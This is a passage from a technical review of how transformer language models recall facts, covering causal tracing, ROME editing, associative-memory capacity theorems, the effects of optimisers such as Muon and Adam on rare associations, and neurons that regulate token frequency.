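Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed this process in the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and in GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which it answered correctly, and found three stages:

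1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token ("Music") with information about the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector, and add it to the vector at the final position.

To test the first stage, the researchers passed the subject's vector through the output layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In GPT-2, the average of the subject's token embeddings reached only 4.1%, so the model's layers added most of this information.

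They then set the output of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. Removing the early feed-forward layers reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

For the other two stages, they blocked attention from the final position to selected words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. They concluded from this order that the relation reaches the final position before the attribute does.

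Finally, they found that in GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer at the final position had the answer as its top token in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The attention heads did more than pass on a finished answer, because the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before a head extracted it.

Attention heads also seem to store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, some head's value-output map already linked one of the subject's tokens to the attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) similarly describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the correct attribute add up.

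Reading intermediate vectors through the output layer is only an approximation, particularly in early layers. The blocking experiments don't have this weakness, but information can still move between positions in unblocked layers.

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset with 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects but only 749 different answers, an average of about 29 records per answer. These experiments therefore concern rare associations much more than rare output tokens. A model might behave differently when it has to answer with a name it has hardly ever produced.

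### Finding a fact and changing it

CounterFact comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who tried to find where a model keeps a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
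2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one saved vector back in place. If the probability recovers, that vector carried information the prediction needs.

Across 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at this token recovered at most 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These results agree well with the stages that Geva and her colleagues later described, although they found the enrichment spread over earlier layers too.

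Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject. They tested this by writing new facts into a single layer with rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as an associative memory that maps a key to a value. Here, "key" means the full list of neuron activations, not the input vector of one neuron.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first computed the key $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. Next, they searched for a layer output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" without changing much else about the Space Needle. They then replaced the matrix with

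$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small if the two keys have little in common. The matrix $C$ records how activations vary together in Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the edit away from directions that many other keys use. (The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.)

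On 7,500 false facts, the new answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also achieved 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

Edits only work in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city doesn't automatically change its answer when given the city and prompted for its landmark. The memory returns a value for a key, so the reverse question needs another entry. Training on a rare association in one order may not be enough for the model to recall it in the other.

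### Does editing confirm the location?

The edits worked best at the token and in roughly the layers that tracing had identified, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation. Their comparison averaged over many facts, whereas *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

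Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. In layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit successfully.

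The lack of variation in ROME's scores can't be the whole reason that tracing explained so little of the editing success. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

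Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where a prediction's information passes through the network, but an edit can also change the output from other layers, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the original fact was in that layer. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token.

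### Looking for facts in single neurons

If each fact had its own neuron, one could find that neuron and read its key and value. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a factual answer, and they called the top contributors knowledge neurons. When Meng and colleagues used this method to edit facts, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit. The editing step may have failed rather than the search, but the result gives little support to the idea of one neuron per fact.

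In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain completely how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They tested it on 1,500 athletes, including Michael Jordan. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies him, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can look up "basketball".

The attempt partly succeeded. The team found that early attention layers combine a name's tokens at the last one, and that the next few feed-forward layers turn them into a vector from which a linear projection can recover the sport. They reduced the lookup to five feed-forward layers that took the summed name tokens as input, and this small model still gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

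But the researchers could not work out how the five layers perform the lookup. No single layer or small group of neurons held the facts. The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. There may also be little to discover, because the letters of a name don't imply a sport, so the lookup table has no general rule to find. The team recommends studying the vectors these layers output and treating the lookup itself as a black box.

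This account may explain why a name like "Musa Pidcock" is difficult to recall. The early layers have to recognise the whole combination of tokens, and the model would have had few chances to learn it during training. This is a conjecture, because the study used athletes whose sport the model knew.

### Newer models and newer explanations

The studies of tracing, editing and the three stages all relied on GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated this kind of analysis on several model families. It confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that facts were concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models. The location of facts evidently depends on the model's architecture or training, so combining results from different models requires care. Saanum and colleagues' evidence on copying, for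 example, came from Qwen2.5 models.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends examining neurons directly. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into more readable features. The paper's claim is about readability, though, and a readable neuron need not hold a complete fact. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues still call the mechanisms of fact storage unclear, and they construct layers that store chosen facts instead of searching for facts in trained layers.

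*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani et al., 2026) studies prompts in which the context determines which fact to recall. After "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie →", the model has to infer that the relation is nationality and then recall Poland. An induction head can't copy the answer because Poland doesn't occur in the context.

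In one study, researchers gave a one-layer transformer a feed-forward layer that already stored combinations of subject, relation and answer, and trained only its attention. They proved that the model can learn the task from few examples. The attention head learns to give equal weight to the two members of each example pair but different weights to different pairs, and the feed-forward layer then supplies the relation and the answer. In experiments, a similar pattern appeared when the feed-forward layer had learned its facts through training. The model is tiny and artificial, but it shows that attention can use the context to select a stored fact without copying anything from the context.

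### Bigrams, facts and memorised passages

"Stored in the weights" can refer to at least three things, and they require different amounts of information from the context.

A bigram requires only the current token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues that replaces the feed-forward layer with a single matrix:

$$W_F = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} \log p(t \mid s)\; u_t\, e_s^{\top}.$$

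Here $e_s$ is the embedding of the current token and $p(t \mid s)$ is how often token $t$ follows it. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, multiplying $W_F$ by the embedding of "Avada" leaves little except the entries for "Avada". If "Kedavra" follows 90% of the time, its score is −0.11, while a token that follows once in a million times gets −13.8. The construction proves that a layer can store bigrams this way, and the lower-layer keys that respond to a text's last word are consistent with it. It doesn't show where a large model stores them. The model could also store them elsewhere, because the current token's embedding is one of the terms that add up to the logits in Ferrando and colleagues' decomposition.

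To recall a fact about an entity, a model needs both the subject and the relation, which usually come from different token positions. In GPT-type models, researchers have traced recall to early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and to attention heads in later layers that extract the attribute. Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

Recalling a memorised passage requires more preceding text, because two passages can share several words before they diverge. There is also less evidence about how models do this. Geva and colleagues cite Haviv and colleagues (2023), who intervened in models completing idioms and found that early feed-forward layers were crucial for memorised predictions. But an idiom is only a few words long and usually appears in many documents. Recalling a page that a model saw only a few times might involve other parts of the network.

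## How much an associative memory holds and why rare associations fail

A matrix that stores bigrams, such as the one Bietti and colleagues constructed, works best when the embeddings are perpendicular. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, so the embeddings of a 50,000-token vocabulary can't all be perpendicular. Each lookup therefore picks up a little of every other stored pair. Unlike common pairs, rare pairs are often stored too weakly to survive this interference.

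### The right answer and the interference

The simplest model of the problem is the linear associative memory, which goes back to Kohonen (1972). It is a single matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Every input $x$ has a key vector $e_x$, every possible answer $y$ has a value vector $u_y$, and $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$. The matrix is a weighted sum of outer products:

$$W = \sum_x q(x)\, u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}.$$

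If $e_x$ has length one, the outer product $u_{f(x)} e_x^{\top}$ turns $e_x$ into $u_{f(x)}$ and turns any vector perpendicular to $e_x$ into zero. The weight $q(x)$ sets the strength of the pair. The answer $y$ gets the score $u_y^{\top} W e_x$, much as a token gets its logit from the output layer. Substituting the sum for $W$ gives

$$u_y^{\top} W e_x = \sum_{x'} q(x')\,(u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})\,(e_{x'} \cdot e_x).$$

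For the right answer, the term with $x' = x$ is $q(x) \times 1 \times 1$. This is the signal, and the other terms are interference. If a wrong answer $y$ belongs to another stored input $z$, its score includes the term $q(z)\,(e_z \cdot e_x)$. This term contains only one small dot product, because $u_y \cdot u_y = 1$, while most of the remaining terms contain two.

The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 1{,}000$ the standard deviation is about 0.03, and the product of two such dot products is about 0.001 in magnitude.

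### A rare pair against a common one

Suppose a matrix with $d = 1{,}000$ holds just two pairs: "Los" → "Angeles" with weight 1 and "Avada" → "Kedavra" with weight 0.01. Let $a$ be the dot product of the two keys and $b$ that of the two values. Given "Avada", the scores are

$$\text{Kedavra: } 0.01 + ab, \qquad \text{Angeles: } a + 0.01\,b.$$

The difference is $(0.01 - a)(1 - b)$. Since $b$ is less than 1, "Kedavra" scores higher exactly when $a$ is below 0.01. But $a$ typically has magnitude 0.03, and in about 38% of random draws it exceeds 0.01 and the matrix completes "Avada" with "Angeles". For the common pair, the difference in favour of "Angeles" given "Los" is $(1 - b)(1 - 0.01a)$, which is always positive, so the matrix always completes "Los" correctly.

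Each additional common pair adds another token that can outscore "Kedavra". With ten common pairs of weight 1, "Kedavra" scores highest in only about 1% of draws, and with a hundred it almost never does. If its weight were 0.15 instead of 0.01, it would score highest in more than 99% of draws, even with a hundred common pairs.

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, prove a general version of this for random vectors. An input is at risk if

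$$3(d+1)\,q(x)^2 \le Q_\infty,$$

where $Q_\infty$ is the largest sum of squared weights that any single answer collects. Inputs that meet this condition add at least a twentieth of their combined probability to the expected error. In the example, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 1. Any weight below about 0.018 would meet the condition.

### Room for more pairs than dimensions

The matrix in the example has a million entries and could hold tens of thousands of pairs with equal weights. It fails with only two pairs, so lack of capacity can't be the reason.

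Suppose it stores $n$ one-to-one pairs, each with weight 1. The right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer collects about $n$ products of size $1/d$ with random signs, which partly cancel and leave a total of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. For 10,000 pairs, that is 0.1. The right answer has to beat the largest of all these wrong scores, which is around $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ times the typical one, or 0.43. The right answer still wins. The limit comes where the largest wrong score reaches 1:

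$$\frac{\sqrt{2n \ln n}}{d} = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d^2 = 2n \ln n.$$

For $d = 1{,}000$, this gives about 46,500 pairs. Picking one of 46,500 answers takes 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds roughly 0.7 bits per entry.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that this rough argument gives the exact limit for large $d$ and Gaussian random vectors. If $d^2/(n \ln n)$ stays above 2, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every pair, and if it stays below 2, no matrix does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, used methods from statistical physics to find the same threshold in a simplified problem where each input has its own set of wrong answers. The matrices they trained stored more pairs than the formula predicts, because capacity approaches the limit slowly as $d$ grows.

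The plain sum of outer products doesn't reach this limit. Barnfield and colleagues prove that it works when $d^2/(n \ln n)$ is above 8, or up to about 13,000 pairs for $d = 1{,}000$. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores vary widely, and some are higher than necessary while others are too low. Giorlandino and colleagues found that a matrix trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, does better by raising each right score just above the largest wrong one.

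When a memory fails to rank the right answer first, that answer may still be near the top. Barnfield and colleagues derive a formula for this weaker goal, which implies that a matrix with $d = 1{,}000$ could keep nearly all of about 123,000 right answers within the top 1% of candidates. Such a partial result could help in a transformer, because many components add to the same logit.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) gave the first results on this scale in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, a matrix can store about $d^2$ pairs and a feed-forward layer of hidden width $m$ can store about $md$, so capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights. When they trained both kinds of memory, the number of pairs stored with 99% accuracy grew as predicted. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store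 facts in either its attention matrices or its feed-forward layer, if the one it uses is large enough. That may be why researchers found facts in different places in GPT-type and Qwen-based models.

Cabannes and colleagues, however, find that a matrix stores at most about $d$ pairs. The two results are compatible because Nichani and colleagues assume that each input has its own answer, while Cabannes and colleagues let many inputs share one. Suppose 10,000 inputs share five answers. Each wrong answer then belongs to 2,000 stored inputs, and each of those adds a term with one small dot product instead of a product of two. The interference rises from 0.1 with one-to-one pairs to about $\sqrt{2{,}000/1{,}000} = 1.4$, which is larger than the signal.

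Real associations fall somewhere in between. CounterFact has about 29 records per answer, which would add only about 0.17. But a token such as "the" follows thousands of different words, so it probably competes with a rare answer much more strongly than "Angeles" does.

### Hand-built layers and what a transformer can use

These theorems count a pair as stored if the right answer scores highest by any margin. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *MLPs are Hebbians* that a transformer needs a larger margin. They trained a feed-forward layer to store a set of facts and inserted it into a small transformer, with both parts frozen. The transformer's attention had to find a key token among junk tokens and pass it to the layer. As they widened the layer, it stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin rose above zero, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until that margin was well above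 zero. This is because attention never isolates the key perfectly, so the layer receives a slightly distorted version of it.

Garcia and colleagues also built a layer directly from a formula, without training its weights. For $F$ facts with random keys and values, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \ln F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. Since every fact in this layer has the same weight, the guarantee doesn't cover a rare fact stored at a hundredth of the strength of the others. Its signal would be far smaller, and distortion from attention could easily wipe it out.

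To store the same number of facts, the feed-forward construction of Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as the best version from Garcia and colleagues, and roughly 15 to 63 times as many when a transformer had to use the layer.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers had earlier built a layer that compresses the answers. One part maps each key to a short code, and another expands the code into the answer. The researchers found a trade-off between how many facts such a layer holds and how well a transformer can use them. When they replaced the whole MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored new facts, the transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%.

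These layers show that a transformer can use densely packed facts, but not that training packs facts the same way. Garcia and colleagues prove that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten as an associative memory over a set of examples, provided its hidden units don't duplicate each other on those examples. This is useful for analysing a layer, but it isn't evidence that the layer learned those examples as separate facts, because the proof holds however the layer was trained.

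### How training sets the weights

To see what weighting costs, Cabannes and colleagues assumed that the $x$-th most frequent input has a frequency proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. The error with unlimited data then depends on how the matrix weights its pairs:

- If it weights each pair by its frequency, the error shrinks like $d^{-(\alpha-1)/2\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, a hundredfold increase in $d$ divides the error by about 3.
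- If it gives the $d$ or so most frequent pairs equal weight and leaves out the rest, the error shrinks like $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. The same increase in $d$ then divides the error by 100.

No choice of weights has a better worst-case rate than the second scheme, which gives up on the rarest pairs completely so that the moderately rare ones survive. (The classic form of Zipf's law for words has $\alpha = 1$, just outside the range of these results, and puts more of the text in the tail.)

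With limited data, some pairs never appear in training. This adds an error that shrinks like $T^{-1+1/\alpha}$ for $T$ training examples, however large the matrix is.

Ordinary gradient descent starts out close to the first scheme. When a pair comes up, a training step adds roughly $\gamma(1-p)$ times its outer product to $W$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability that the model already gives the right answer. Cabannes and colleagues approximate the effect on the pair's weight as

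$$q \;\leftarrow\; q + \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{q}/M},$$

where $M$ is the number of possible answers. The weight grows by about $\gamma$ with each occurrence until the model predicts the answer well, and then it grows more slowly. The approximation ignores interference, so it is best when $d$ is much larger than the number of pairs. With 50,000 possible answers, it gives the following weights:

| Step size | Weight after 100 occurrences | Weight after 10,000 occurrences | Ratio |
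|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 15 |
| 1 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 1.3 |

The first row has the same weights as "Kedavra" and "Angeles" in the example. Larger steps bring the weights closer together because further training soon adds little to the common pair's weight, but a large step for one pair can overwrite others.

The rare pair can catch up if training continues. As long as the model completes "Avada" wrongly, each occurrence adds almost a full gradient step to the association, while "Los" adds very little once the model predicts "Angeles" confidently. A rare association may therefore fail because training stopped too early, even if the matrix has room for it.

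### Adam and gradient descent

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how quickly a model learns the rare pairs. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients still change at a reasonable pace. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kunstner and colleagues (2024) found Adam outperforms gradient descent when class frequencies follow a power law. In next-token prediction, each vocabulary entry is a class. The paper also cites a proof by Kunstner and Bach that a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, beats gradient descent at learning bigrams.

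*A Tale of Tails* (2024) likens Adam to a scheme that gives every pair seen in training the same weight, regardless of frequency. The comparison is most accurate when each pair has its own matrix entries. If the embeddings overlap, each entry mixes contributions from many pairs, and the common pairs can largely determine its sign.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that this difference matters for facts with two levels of frequency and perpendicular embeddings. They look at the probability of the right answer for the least well-learned fact once the model is nearly certain of the best-learned one. With gradient descent, this probability approaches zero as the number of facts grows. With simplified Adam, it stays high for some sets of perpendicular embeddings and approaches zero for others.

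### Muon and the tail

Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all the strengths to about 1:

$$G = U S V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; U V^{\top}.$$

At the start of training, the gradient of an associative memory is roughly the sum of the outer products for all associations, each weighted by the association's frequency. If the embeddings are perpendicular, these frequencies are the singular values. An optimizer that sets every singular value to 1 therefore turns a gradient with "Angeles" at strength 1 and "Kedavra" at strength 0.01 into an update with both at strength 1.

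When there are more pairs than dimensions, many pairs have to share directions, and Muon can't equalise them all. Kim and colleagues calculated that, with random embeddings and frequencies proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a single large-batch step stores about the $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$ most frequent pairs with Muon and about $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ with gradient descent. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, that is 10,000 pairs with Muon and 10 with gradient descent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

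Small batches remove Muon's advantage because neither optimiser can learn a pair that isn't in the batch. The advantage is also largest early in training. In a simplified version of longer training, gradient descent needs three steps to learn more than $d$ pairs in this example, but it then follows the same growth rule as Muon. Both approach the limit of about $d^2$ pairs.

Wang and colleagues compared the optimisers on a transformer with 160 million weights, trained for 10,000 steps on the FineWeb corpus. They used Muon for some of the weight matrices and Adam for the others:

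| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None (Adam throughout) | 3.92 |
| Query-key | 3.89 |
| Value-output | 3.76 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 3.72 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.70 |
| Value-output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.57 |

Using Muon only for the value-output and feed-forward matrices achieved 94% of the full improvement. Using it only for the query-key matrices achieved 9%, although they have as many weights as the value-output matrices. Wang and colleagues regard the value-output and feed-forward matrices as the model's associative memories, so the result fits their explanation. It doesn't show that better recall produced the whole gain, because induction heads also use value-output matrices to copy. The loss is also averaged over all tokens, so it could improve even if predictions of rare tokens didn't.

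To test rare facts directly, they ran a second experiment in which they trained a model of the same size on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, such as where someone works, and made some people appear far more often than others. All the optimisers quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rare ones, gradient descent with momentum did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did clearly better than Adam. Using Muon only for the value-output and feed-forward matrices kept most of this benefit, while using it only for the query-key matrices helped little.

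This is good evidence that the optimiser affects recall of rare facts, but weaker evidence about rare tokens, because a rarely mentioned person can work for a company whose name appears in many other answers. The researchers also scored only the first token of each answer.

Uneven frequencies of subjects and relations can slow down recall even if every fact appears equally often. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, gave a simplified attention model facts about 64 subjects and 16 relations, in all combinations. Each subject appears a quarter as often as each relation, and an idealised form of gradient descent took about twice as long to learn the subject part of the answer as the relation part. With idealised Muon, the model learned both parts at about the same time. A model that has learned only the relation part would spread its probability over many capitals when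 asked for the capital of France. Nichani and colleagues call this the hallucination stage of training.

Balanced learning can have drawbacks. Li and colleagues cite Dragutinović and colleagues (2026), who found that simplified Muon can make a model less likely to discover structure shared by several tasks and more likely to rely on misleading features.

### How real embeddings and keys differ

The capacity theorems assume random vectors, but the embeddings in language models cluster in some directions. In the two-pair example, where the common pair has a weight of 1, the rare answer wins only if its weight exceeds the dot product of the two keys. For random keys, a weight of 0.1 is nearly always enough. If the keys have a dot product of 0.3, perhaps because they represent two people with similar names and careers, the rare pair needs a weight above 0.3. The strongest competing answer is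 then likely to belong to a well-known person of the same kind.

Wang and colleagues checked the internal vectors of Llama-3-8B for 3,000 CounterFact facts and found average angles close to 90 degrees. This supports their assumption that embeddings are perpendicular, but the average could be close to 90 degrees even if a few pairs were similar, and similar pairs cause the most interference. Garcia and colleagues allow for clustered keys or values in their theory and find that clustering reduces the margin.

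Value vectors also differ in length. Dugan and colleagues give the example of two answers whose vectors point in the same direction, one twice as long as the other. If the layer outputs the shorter vector exactly, the longer one still gets the higher score. The layer can select the shorter one only by outputting a vector that points the opposite way. Training can avoid some of these problems by moving embeddings apart, but the theorems assume the embeddings are fixed.

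Most of these models also simplify the keys by using a single token to identify each fact. In a transformer, earlier layers have to assemble the key for a name like "Musa Pidcock". If that key is inaccurate, the associative memory needs a larger margin to return the right answer.

Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, studied a one-layer transformer that has to find one informative token in a sequence and recall the answer associated with it. The model can learn this with close to the smallest possible number of weights and training examples when sequences are short, but it needs more of one or the other when they are long, because irrelevant tokens add more noise to the gradient. A rare fact that mostly appears in long passages may therefore need more repetitions than the capacity formulas suggest. The analysis doesn't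 show how many, since it covers only three gradient steps and treats all tokens as equally frequent.

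## The output layer, frequency neurons and rare-token neurons

The output layer scores each token by comparing the final vector $h$ with that token's output vector $u_v$, whether the information in $h$ came from an induction head copying a token or from the feed-forward layers recalling one. The output vectors also carry information about how common each token is, so training frequency can affect a copied token's score even after an attention head has found the right position to copy from.

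### How the output layer stores token frequency

Each training step changes the output vector of every token in the vocabulary, including all the wrong ones. With a step size of $\eta$ and $y$ as the token that came next, gradient descent makes the change

$$\Delta u_v = \eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[v=y] - p(v)\bigr)\,h,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. The right token's vector moves towards $h$, and every other vector moves away from it by an amount that depends on the probability the model gave that token. For a rare token, there are a few large pulls and a great many tiny pushes.

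The vector $h$ can be split into a part $c$ that is the same in every context and a part $h'$ that varies. The logit becomes $u_v \cdot c + u_v \cdot h'$, and the first term is a fixed number for each token. Along the direction of $c$, the pulls and pushes balance when the model's average probability for the token equals the token's frequency. In a model that ignored the context, the fixed term would be the logarithm of the frequency plus a constant. The fixed term for a token that makes up 5% of the text would be 10.8 higher than for one that occurs once in a million tokens, and copying or recall has to make up this difference.

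In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues looked for such fixed terms in GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. They found that bias parameters near the output play a large part in making predictions reflect word frequency (*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*).

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that a token's output vector reflects how often the token appeared in training. They averaged the output vectors of vocabulary entries known to be unused. Because these tokens are never the right answer, training pushes their vectors in a similar direction, so a token's distance from the average should indicate its frequency. They checked this on OLMo v1.7 7B, an open model for which they could get token counts from the training data. The distance correlated strongly with the counts over ten orders of magnitude, so it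 distinguishes common tokens from moderately rare ones as well as detecting unused entries.

### Token-frequency neurons and entropy neurons

A fixed term favours common tokens by the same amount in every context, but a model should rely more on base rates when the context gives little information about the next token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes two kinds of neuron in the last layers that make this adjustment.

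Token-frequency neurons change every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If one of them adds $0.1 \ln f(v)$ to the logit of a token $v$ with frequency $f(v)$, the logit of a one-in-a-million token falls by 1.38 and that of a token with 5% frequency falls by 0.30. The odds therefore shift by a factor of about three toward the common token. With the opposite sign, the same neuron would shift the odds toward rare tokens.

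Entropy neurons work indirectly. They write large values in directions that the output layer almost ignores, so they hardly change any logit by themselves. But they make the vector longer, and the normalisation step before the output layer then shrinks everything else in it. In GPT-2, this step divides the residual stream vector $x$ by its spread $\sigma$ after subtracting the mean $\mu$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight $g$, and finally adds a fixed vector $b$:

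$$h = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b.$$

A larger $\sigma$ shrinks the first term but does not change $b$. If $b$ encodes token frequency, the prediction moves towards the base rates. Suppose the context favours "Ber" over "the" by 14 logits, while the fixed term favours "the" by 10.8. "Ber" then leads by 3.2 logits and is about 25 times as probable. If an entropy neuron shrinks the context's contribution by a quarter, to 10.5, "the" becomes slightly more probable. In a model whose normalisation adds no fixed vector, the same neuron would only flatten the distribution, and "Ber" would remain more probable.

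Falling back on common tokens when it is uncertain helps a model keep its average loss low, because a confident wrong guess adds a lot to the loss. As a result, the model often discounts weak evidence for a rare token, whether the evidence comes from an earlier mention or from the weights. Stolfo and colleagues also saw entropy neurons regulate confidence while a model continued a repeated sequence, so this applies to copying too.

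### A small group of neurons with large effects on rare tokens

If some neurons push all rare tokens up or down together, removing them should change the loss on rare tokens more than on common ones. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons with unusually large effects of this kind in the last feed-forward layer. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation $\bar m_i$ and measured

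$$\text{effect}(i) = \text{mean of } \bigl|\,\text{loss}(\tilde x) - \text{loss}(x)\,\bigr|, \qquad \tilde x = x + (\bar m_i - m_i)\,v_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's actual activation and $v_i$ its value vector. The average runs over rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, a corpus of web text.

When the researchers sorted the neurons by effect, most of the influential ones followed a power law: the logarithm of the effect fell linearly with the logarithm of the rank. A few neurons at the top lay clearly above this line, on what the researchers call a plateau. In Pythia-410M, 1.7% of the layer's neurons were on the plateau, and 87.4% had so little effect that they fell below the line. The plateau was absent early in training and grew gradually.

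In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) extend their earlier work from the same year to more models. They report a plateau of around 1% of neurons for rare tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. For common tokens, the power law continued smoothly through the top-ranked neurons.

They then asked whether the plateau neurons form a separate module, as a specialised part of the network might. They measured how many dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the variation in the neurons' activity, as a share of the number of neurons. This share is lower if the neurons tend to act together. They also measured modularity, a score for how cleanly the neurons divide into groups with related activity.

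| Model | Dimensions needed: plateau | Dimensions needed: random neurons | Modularity: plateau | Modularity: random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

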